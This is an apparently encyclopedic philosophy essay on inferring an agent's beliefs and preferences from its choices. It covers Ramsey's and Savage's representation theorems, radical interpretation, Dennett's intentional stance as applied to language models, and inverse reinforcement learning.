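A person who carries an umbrella probably wants to stay dry and expects rain. But they might want to get wet, expect a clear sky, and believe a prankster has filled the folded umbrella with water. Either combination would make carrying the umbrella sensible, so the choice alone does not show what the person wants or believes.

A choice can also leave the strength of an agent's beliefs and preferences ambiguous. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a walker's utility by 1. One walker thinks the chance of rain is 20% and would lose 10 units of utility by getting soaked, so the umbrella prevents an expected loss of 2. Another thinks the chance is 80% but would lose only 2.5 units, so the umbrella again prevents an expected loss of 2. Both carry the umbrella because the expected loss it prevents is greater than the 1 unit they lose by carrying it.

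### Ramsey's method

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure both preferences and beliefs from choices between gambles. He thought a degree of belief had no precise meaning until someone specified how to measure it, although *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* stresses that he did not equate belief with any measuring procedure. His four-step method assumes that the subject maximises expected utility.

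1. Find a proposition that the subject does not care about. Ramsey called such a proposition "ethically neutral", meaning that two courses of the world that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to the subject. Whether a certain coin lands heads is a good candidate.
2. Check that the subject believes it to degree one half. Offer a good outcome on heads and a bad one on tails, or the same gamble with heads and tails swapped. A subject who is indifferent between the two gambles must think heads and tails equally likely.
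3. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. Suppose the subject is indifferent between "$\omega_1$ if heads, $\omega_4$ if tails" and "$\omega_2$ if heads, $\omega_3$ if tails". As MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show, the probabilities of one half cancel, leaving $U(\omega_1)-U(\omega_2)=U(\omega_3)-U(\omega_4)$. Repeating this marks out equal intervals of utility, like the marks on a ruler.
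4. Use the finished scale to read degrees of belief from bets on other propositions.

Suppose a walker cares about rain only because it can get her wet. Her best outcome is a dry walk without an umbrella, and her worst is getting soaked. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can assign these outcomes utilities of 8 and 0. If she ranks damp shoes equal to a coin toss between the two, damp shoes have a utility of 4. If she ranks a dry walk with an umbrella equal to a coin toss between the best outcome and damp shoes, the walk with an umbrella has a utility of 6.

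Now suppose that one morning she is indifferent between taking the umbrella, which guarantees 6, and leaving it at home, which gives 8 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Then

$$6 = 8\,(1-P(\text{rain})),$$

so she gives rain a probability of one quarter.

The method requires gambles that nobody can offer, such as one in which a coin toss decides whether the walker gets rained on. To get around this, Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had convinced the subject that he had the powers of the Almighty. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, describes a different difficulty that the philosopher Donald Davidson saw. The experimenter has to explain the gambles in words, and so must already understand the subject's language.

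### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage removed the need to start with a neutral proposition. His theory has states (ways the world might be), consequences (ways things might turn out for the agent), and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. Taking the umbrella is an act that leads to a dry walk with an umbrella whether or not it rains. The data are the agent's ranking of all the acts. Savage proved that if this ranking satisfies his axioms, it matches a ranking by expected utility for exactly one probability function over the states and one utility function, whose scale and zero point are arbitrary.

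Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets with the same prize. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on a late bus, it counts as considering rain more probable. Turning these comparisons into numbers requires states that can be divided as finely as necessary. An observer could arrange this by adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of each state.

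Savage's axioms include familiar ones such as completeness, transitivity and a version of independence. Two further assumptions matter more for separating preferences from beliefs. Savage assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. He also assumes that the agent can rank every assignment of consequences to states, including strange ones such as getting soaked if the day is dry and staying dry without an umbrella if it rains.

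Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, points out that Savage probably did not mean that all the acts in his theory were available, since an agent who could perform any of them would simply choose one that guaranteed the best consequence. An observer must then find out how the agent ranks acts that are not available. Suppose an agent has a hundred options and the observer wants to know how it ranks the 83rd against the 84th. Asking what the agent would choose if those were the only two might reveal little about its present preferences, because the agent would have to believe that the other 98 had disappeared, and this would probably change many of its other beliefs. Elliott concludes that, for a rich set of options, even hypothetical choices do not determine an agent's preferences, let alone its beliefs.

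### Different beliefs, same choices

Even with a full ranking of acts, Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that consequences have the same value in every state. Suppose that on another morning the walker thinks rain is as likely as not. The table shows her attitudes under that interpretation and under a rival one.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First interpretation: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
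| Utility of taking the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of leaving it | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Second interpretation: probability** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of taking the umbrella | 3.75 | 15 | 6 |
| Utility of leaving it | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The second interpretation multiplies every utility in the rain by 0.625 and every utility in dry weather by 2.5. Since $0.8\times0.625$ and $0.2\times2.5$ both equal 0.5, every act keeps its expected utility, including acts that are not in the table. An observer therefore could not work out from any choice between acts whether the walker thinks rain is as likely as not, or is fairly sure of rain but cares less about what happens to her in it.

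Savage's assumption rules out the second interpretation because it assigns the same dry walk with an umbrella a utility of 3.75 in one state and 15 in the other. But real utilities often depend on the state. A hundred pounds is more useful to someone who has just lost their job, so a person's willingness to bet on losing their job reflects how much they would need the money as well as how likely they think the loss is. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that an agent with state-dependent utilities may satisfy all the axioms and still have its attitudes misdescribed by the theorem.

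An observer could try to fix this by including the weather in the consequence, so that a dry walk under an umbrella in the rain and the same walk on a dry day are different consequences. But Savage's theory then requires the agent to rank an act that leads to a walk in the rain even if it does not rain. Ramsey's method handles this better because its outcomes are whole courses of the world, including the weather, but for the same reason it requires an experimenter with the powers of the Almighty.

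Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) changes both the scale of belief and the decision rule. His scale runs from 1 to 10, with $b = 9p+1$, where $p$ is the ordinary probability. On the morning when rain is as likely as not, rain and no rain each score 5.5. These add up to 11, but certainty scores 10, so the scores are not probabilities. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies each utility by $b-1$ and adds the results. Taking the umbrella scores $6\times4.5+6\times4.5=54$, and leaving it scores $8\times4.5=36$. The totals are always nine times the expected utility, so this agent chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Savage's theorem picks out one probability function only if the observer has already assumed that beliefs are probabilities and that the agent maximises expected utility.

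Other scales change more than the units. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of $1/(1-p)-2$, which still keeps propositions in the same order of likelihood. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 is bigger than the step from 0.75 to 0.9 on the ordinary scale, but on theirs the first step is 2 and the second is 6.

Zynda responds that only the features shared by every representation that fits the preferences are real. On this view, the walker may think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that facts about how much more likely someone thinks one thing is than another help to explain behaviour. Most people would instantly stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in belief seems to explain why they hesitate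 only in the second case.

### Do the functions describe the agent?

Meacham and Weisberg reject the use of representation theorems, such as Savage's, to define what beliefs and desires are. In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would put her there, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Such a theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

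Using the theorem requires a further assumption that connects its functions with the agent's attitudes. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. Some drivers go three miles further to save ten cents a gallon, and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. Many people would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If the assumption is a definition, so that beliefs and utilities are whatever the theorem assigns, then people whose choices violate the axioms have neither. Everyone else maximises expected utility automatically, so advising them to do so would be pointless. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that belief and desire are notions from everyday psychology, to be made precise by empirical research.

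The best reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that the expected utility representation may best explain the choices even though it is not the only possible explanation. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if Holmes's attitudes changed completely but all his preferences stayed the same. Zynda's agent is similarly odd because it adds 1 to a number and then subtracts it again.

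This reply works well when an agent's choices fit expected utility closely and the alternatives are contrived. It works less well against state-dependent utilities, which are common. It can also count against expected utility itself. Meacham and Weisberg argue that rival theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, explain human choices better. An observer who looks for the best explanation also has no reason to consider only choices. For example, if the walker has just heard a forecast of heavy rain, that is good evidence that she expects rain.

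### Charity

Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis both asked how someone could interpret a person while knowing nothing about that person's beliefs, desires or language, a task known as radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter first finds out which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, then uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to infer degrees of belief and desire from these preferences. Finally, the interpreter applies the principle of charity, assigning meanings to the sentences so that most of those the speaker accepts are true. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Davidson describes the aim as a theory that finds the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards.

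Davidson thought that consistency was part of what it means to have preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If measurements implied that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would not know what they measured. An interpreter who finds a cycle of preferences should likewise look for another interpretation.

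In the umbrella case, the principle of charity quickly rules against the story about the prankster, since that story involves a strange wish and probably a false belief. Colin McGinn doubts that interpretation needs so much agreement. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, he argues that if interpretation were charitable by nature, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world could not arise, which is absurd. He instead starts with what the subject perceives and then attributes beliefs.

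Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine what he believes, desires and means. He proposes six principles that the answer should satisfy together as far as possible. Four concern language; one of these, for example, requires that Karl's sentences normally express what he believes. Another, the Rationalization Principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his movements, so that what he does has the highest expected utility among the things he could do.

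Lewis's Principle of Charity requires that Karl, the person being interpreted, believe and desire what he ought to, with allowances for his life history. A single learning method should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single set of basic values should likewise produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. If every umbrella Karl has opened was full of water, a charitable interpreter should conclude that he expects the next one to be full too. Lewis adds that training can alter someone's learning method and basic values, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

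Rationalization alone would leave far too much open, even if we knew everything Karl would do after every possible course of experience. Elliott illustrates this with three possible worlds that differ only in ways that never affect what Karl perceives or does.

| World | Belief, value (first interpretation) | Belief, value (second interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 7 |
| 2 | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 7 |
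| 3 | 0.3, 9 | 0, 5 |

The three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7 under both interpretations, so Karl makes the same choices under either one, whatever he later learns. Yet he considers world 3 the most likely and the best of the three under the first interpretation, and impossible and the worst under the second.

Lewis's later answer, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), was that some beliefs and desires are better candidates for attribution than others. He favored those that involve natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Green is a fairly natural property, unlike "grue", which means green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald that Karl has seen is also grue, but an interpreter should presume that he expects the next one to be green. The interpreter should likewise presume that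 Karl wants a long life, rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday and, in that case, a life lasting an even number of weeks.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that decision theory can support radical interpretation. They argue that any version based on existing theories either leaves the right interpretation undetermined, does not apply to ordinary people, or relies on information the interpreter cannot have.

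### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says they want a saucer of mud. When asked what for, they say they just want it. Anscombe thought nobody could understand this as a desire until the person explained what was desirable about the mud.

Suppose a robot fills a saucer with mud every evening and guards it until morning. It may want the mud for its own sake, or it may want to feed its owner and believe that mud is food. Davidson's version of charity favours each interpretation in one respect, because the first gives the robot true beliefs and a pointless aim, while the second gives it a decent aim and a false belief. Rationalization does not help, since the behaviour makes sense under either interpretation. Lewis's preference for natural properties does not help either. It counts against gerrymandered desires, but a desire for a saucer of mud is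 merely peculiar, since mud and saucers are ordinary things.

The robot's history is more useful. If its makers trained it to collect soil samples, we should expect it to be interested in mud, and nothing in its past would have taught it that mud is food. If they trained it to serve porridge and its camera has since failed, the mistaken belief is more likely. Lewis's principle allows for this kind of evidence, but it also assumes that Karl's basic values are roughly ours. Lewis knew that training could change them, but he set this aside because common sense has no exact theory of how. That simplification is reasonable for a person, but training may be the main source of any values a robot has.

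In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that an interpreter should consider Karl together with others of his kind. So the explorer could study other robots of the same model, if there are any.

Charity towards human-like aims can be evidence or prejudice, depending on what the interpreter knows about the kind of system. Suppose that one person in a million wants mud for its own sake, and one in ten thousand mistakes it for something useful. If someone is guarding a saucer of mud, then before any other evidence is considered, a mistake is a hundred times more likely than a desire for mud itself. Charity here summarises what the interpreter knows about people. Nobody has comparable figures for robots of unknown origin, so applying the human figures to them would be prejudice.

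Charity about beliefs carries over to unfamiliar systems better than charity about preferences. Any system that copes well with its surroundings probably represents some of them correctly, whatever its goal. WorstFish, for example, needs accurate information about the position to reliably find the worst chess move, but having that information does not mean it aims to win.

Some philosophers would reject the question, because they think charity is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Lewis considers the objection that his standard for what Karl ought to believe and desire is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person differently. What the robot wants would then depend partly on who interprets it.

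Interpretationism does not require charity about aims. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that language models may meet this condition, whether or not the models are conscious or intelligent. By the same standard, the robot could want a saucer of mud for its own sake, if that desire explained its behaviour better than a mistaken belief about food.

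## The intentional stance

The best-known version of interpretationism starts from the practical problem of predicting what a complicated thing will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. In principle one could trace the signals from the keyboard to the printed reply, but in practice people take this stance only when a computer is broken or unplugged. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program. This is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, and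 will do whatever is most rational given both. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to follow step by step, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was to ask what a good player would do.

Predictions from the intentional stance take the least work, and those from the physical stance are the most reliable. A flaw in a chess program can make an intentional prediction wrong, and filling an alarm clock with liquid helium will make a design prediction wrong. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

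The goals don't have to be sensible. An opponent can often predict WorstFish's moves by assuming that it wants to lose and looking for the worst move, but will mispredict nearly every move by assuming that it wants to win.

### How to ascribe beliefs and desires

A later essay sets out the procedure. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
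2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a working rule, ascribe every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis. For people, the list begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and continues with whatever they believe to be the best means to these.
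4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires, given those beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see cheese on its right and, on its left, a cat waiting at a hole. An observer who attributes to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger, can predict that it will go right without knowing how mice behave in mazes. The observer can also attribute false beliefs or strange desires, but each needs a special explanation. If a robot guards a saucer of mud, for example, the observer would have to explain why it wants mud or why it mistakes mud for food.

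Dennett acknowledges that the reasoning here is circular, because the observer infers desires from beliefs and beliefs from desires. He thinks these inferences need some other basis. Explorers on a distant planet, for example, could assume that natural selection had shaped the creatures they found. They could then identify what helps and harms those creatures, and ascribe to them desires to seek what helps and avoid what harms.

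Language lets us attribute much more specific desires than behaviour alone does. Nobody could tell from watching a silent diner that she wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But language can also make a desire seem more definite than it was. In one of Dennett's examples, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, though the customer may not have had a number in mind. Forced-choice questions can have the same effect.

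### When the ascription is justified

In 1971, Dennett said only that people can predict some machines by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he set aside whether the machines really have any. In *True Believers*, he argued further that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, namely those that the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it.

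Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to a system only if doing so gives new predictive power. This excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Anyone who attributes this belief and desire to the lectern already knows that it will stay put, and chooses them to fit.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this idea more precise by treating a pattern as a way of compressing data. Sending a grid of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form stripes, a sender can describe the stripes in a few dozen bits and then list the exceptions. With nine dots the wrong colour, and about ten bits to locate each one, the whole message needs fewer than 200 bits. Mentioning the stripes saves nothing if a random half of the dots are wrong. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some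 description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

He then imagines a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can run any program. An observer could predict the chess computer's behaviour by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, but one who realised that it was playing chess could work out White's best move in their head. This shortcut saves an enormous amount of calculation, though it fails if the program plays badly or stray cells drift in and break it.

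To apply the intentional stance to preferences, an observer looks for the interpretation of the system, as a roughly rational agent, that best predicts its behaviour. The observer attributes the preferences in that interpretation if it predicts reliably and captures regularities that simpler descriptions miss. Lederman and Mahowald divide the test into three parts: the interpretation should be accurate, it should make predictions in a wide range of circumstances that the observer can specify independently, and those predictions should be easy to derive. The theory that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it fails the second part because only the fall shows when the apple has this desire. Attributing a desire for coffee to a person does better, because it predicts that they will buy some, that they will stop after several cups, and that they may want more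 tomorrow.

### Real patterns and rival interpretations

Robert Nozick objected that beings much cleverer than us might not need the intentional stance. Martians, for example, might be able to predict every human movement from physics alone. If we count as having beliefs and desires only because our observers are not clever enough to predict us without attributing them, then it seems we have them only from a limited point of view.

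Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But many other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what those movements had in common. In another example, a woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour, bringing his boss and a bottle of wine. A human who overhears this can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian would have to calculate the car's path through every junction to reach the same prediction. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior does not depend on them.

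This is a good argument that the patterns exist, but it does not show what produces them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must be sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett treats that as a separate hypothesis, which might be true but does not follow from the success of the stance.

Two patterns can also fit the same behaviour. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but each dismisses as noise some behaviour that the other thinks is significant. Both predict her well over a long period, and neither can improve their own interpretation by studying the other's successes. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she will not, and Ella kills herself. Dennett argues that even this need not show that Brown was right about what she really believed and wanted,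 because Brown has also made wrong predictions, such as whether she would order steak or lobster, and Jones had always allowed for some errors.

Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett's claim is more radical, because Brown and Jones disagree about what will happen and there may still be no further fact about which of them is right. One objection is that evidence from Ella's brain could decide the matter. Dennett grants that details from her last moments would favour Brown, but says that using them means switching to the design or physical stance. Anyone who thinks that preferences are inner states will see those details as a reason to switch.

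Dennett expects such ties to be rare for human beings. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. People do so many different things that rival interpretations seldom fit all of their behavior. The analogy gives less reason to expect ties to be rare for a system that only plays chess or only answers questions, because an observer has much less behavior to interpret.

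### What the observer has to supply

Assuming that a system is rational does not settle what counts as the system. This problem arises for language models as well as for the chess engine that flips a coin before each game. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether the system is the abstract model, a copy running on a particular server, or the short-lived activity in a single chat. He chooses the running copy but sees a case for dividing the system more finely.

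Observers also need a standard for weighing predictive accuracy against the time and effort it takes. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern and is wrong a third of the time, while Brown uses a complicated one and is wrong 5% of the time. Jones may still make more money by betting, because his quicker method lets him place many more bets. Dennett thinks the choice between patterns depends on practical matters such as how dangerous a mistake would be.

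Finally, the third step of the procedure requires a view of the system's function or needs. This is easy to form for a mouse and usually for a chess computer, though someone who knew only that WorstFish contained a strong engine would assume that its function was to win until they saw a few of its moves. It is harder for a language model, which has no hunger and whose function could plausibly be described in several ways, such as predicting text or helping users. Each description would lead an observer to attribute different desires to it.

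### Thermostats

Dennett's criterion seems to apply to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He accepts this, but limits which beliefs and desires an observer should ascribe to it. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment, so it has no beliefs about heat. At most, it believes that something has gone too far in one direction and wants to bring it back.

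If engineers give the thermostat a camera that detects shivering people, tell it that it is in Winnipeg in December, and let it buy its own fuel, it becomes harder to imagine the device doing any other job. The observer can therefore ascribe more specific beliefs and desires to it. According to Dennett, there is no single step at which real beliefs appear.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different signals, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying that it wants food therefore unites behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. The rule has the advantage of depending only on whether such a mechanism exists,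 not on how much the observer knows about it.

Whether thermostats have preferences matters little for predicting their behavior, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to satisfy the preferences of as many systems as possible, because they would then have to count a large number of thermostats.

### Block's lookup table

A different worry is that the right behaviour might have the wrong cause. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

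ELIZA fails if the questioner probes a little, so Block imagines a machine that withstands probing. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all. The case applies to preferences too. If the programmers had written every reply as an opera lover would, the best way to predict the machine would be to suppose that it loved opera.

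One reply to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. If the questioner had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would require $10^{90}$ different final replies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly argues that brains, being finite, must use some compact method to produce such varied behaviour. So when the intentional stance works well on a real system, that is strong evidence that the system is not just looking up answers. But Block's claim is about what intelligence is, and a machine that cannot be built can still be a counterexample to a definition.

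Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA lacks beliefs because treating it as a lookup table is more accurate and predicts its mistakes. That answer does not extend to Block's machine, which makes no mistakes within the hour. Interpretationists must accept that the machine has beliefs and desires, add a condition about internal processing, or say that the pattern identified through the stance is real but belongs to the programmers, who had to think about every reply.

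### Errors

The intentional stance assumes that an agent is rational, which makes its mistakes hard to recognise. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later question its rationality. Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where a bishop can take it. An observer who follows this order will assume that she did not see the bishop, or that she wanted to set a trap, before concluding that she reasoned badly. If she makes the same error in every game, the observer may keep inventing beliefs and desires to explain it.

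Dennett sets some limits. He says an observer should reject an interpretation that needs increasingly absurd additions, such as that someone thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil. If a system is irrational often enough, the observer should fall back on the design stance. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, he says there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. This advice is reasonable, but it does not specify how many additions or how much irrationality an observer should accept.

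### Interpreting language models

One argument that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions comes from their use of names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but GPT-4 cannot have got that reference from its training data. This counts against the rival view that a model is like a library or a photocopier, and that its words have meaning only because people wrote the text it learned from.

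On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether this intention could belong to the people who gave feedback in training, the model's creators, the user or the reader, and find problems with each option. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt. They conclude that such cases are some evidence that models have intentions of their own, though they are somewhat sympathetic to the reply that the invented names do not refer to anyone. Even if the argument succeeds, an intention to use a name in a certain way is very different from a lasting preference about how the world should be.

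Frankish is more sceptical about desires than about beliefs. He asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, including where his bride was on the wedding day and which town a fan should visit to see where he married. The best way to predict the answers was to suppose that the model believed Balzac married in Berdychiv, although in another trial it said Paris. But Frankish sees no reason to think that the model wanted to inform him. Dennett's procedure ascribes the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and informing people meets no need of a language model. Frankish therefore ascribes only a desire to play what he calls the chat game, and whatever desires serve that one. A player of this game gives replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

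This reading is simple and predicts a good deal. It would need additions if a model consistently favoured one of two replies or tasks that were equally good moves in the game. Frankish also says we ascribe more desires to people because their speech is connected with so much other behaviour. A model that runs software and carries out long tasks has some of that other behaviour, so his argument is weaker for it than for a chatbot.

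Philosophers who share Dennett's approach can still disagree about which goal to ascribe to a language model. Dung writes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the best way to predict sufficiently complex foundation models is to ascribe to them the goal of predicting text accurately. Frankish rejects this for chatbots because an observer would need to ascribe very detailed beliefs about sequences of words and would gain nothing over the design stance. They may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind, since developers train a foundation model further to make a chatbot.

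In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot plays a character, and that words such as "believes" and "wants" describe the character. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model says that it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Assuming that the model had one object in mind helps predict its answers within the conversation, but not which object it will name when the user regenerates the reply. A model that first wrote the object down in private notes would behave more like a person. On this view, a preference that a model expresses belongs to the character, and the same model could play another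 character with the opposite preference.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have the representations. In one of their examples, a model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. They are less sure about dispositions to act. They think that models' behaviour in games suggests real plans, but that it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. They contrast their approach with that of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argued in 2025 that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The stricter requirement seems right for preferences, because accurate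 information about a board doesn't determine a program's aim, as with WorstFish.

Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of using a single test: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. ChatGPT acts only when someone sends a prompt, and a model that produces only text relies on people to carry out its suggestions, so both score low on some of these dimensions. They may still have goals in a minimal sense, which Dung takes from Dennett. A higher degree of goal-directedness requires the system to represent how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it. For example, a rat acting on the food's value will stop pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food, whereas a rat pressing out of habit will continue for a while.

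## Inverse reinforcement learning with an assumed decision rule

An observer who takes the intentional stance works out a system's goals by judgement. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018) define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, turns this into a calculation. The observer starts with the possible states and actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action) and a record of what the agent does. The observer then assumes a decision rule, which specifies how the agent would act given any reward function, and looks for reward functions under which that rule produces the observed behaviour.

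Suppose an agent is in a start room with two buttons. The left button opens a door to room L, and the right button opens a door to room R. The agent stays forever in whichever room it enters, and the buttons there do nothing. Its discount rate is 0.9, so one point of reward at every step forever is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ points. Each time the observer puts the agent in the start room, it presses the left button.

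### When a reward fits

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the agent always takes a best action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a list of rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

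$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same matrix when it follows its policy. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

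If the agent gets $x$ points per step in L and $y$ in R, the two rooms are worth $10x$ and $10y$. Pressing left is optimal whenever $x \ge y$, whatever the reward for the start room is.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes because it makes both sides of the inequality zero, just as a constant utility function fits any record of purchases. Amin and Singh point out that more observation cannot rule it out, since zero reward fits every policy in every environment. They also note that a method guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent would misjudge some agents with real preferences, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly as they do. They therefore allow their own method to give any answer for indifferent agents. IRL of this kind assumes that the agent wants something and can only be used to infer what it wants.

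### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Their rule maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\Big[(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s))(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

where the first sum adds up the gap in value between the chosen action and the next best one in each state, and the second favours rewards that are zero in most states. Rewards must stay within fixed limits, or the margin could grow for ever.

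With limits of $-1$ and 1 and $\lambda=1$, the rule gives room L a reward of 1 and room R a reward of $-1$. With limits of 0 and 1, it gives R a reward of zero. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so whether it counts as disliking R depends on the limits the observer picked. If $\lambda$ is above 10, the rule returns zero reward everywhere.

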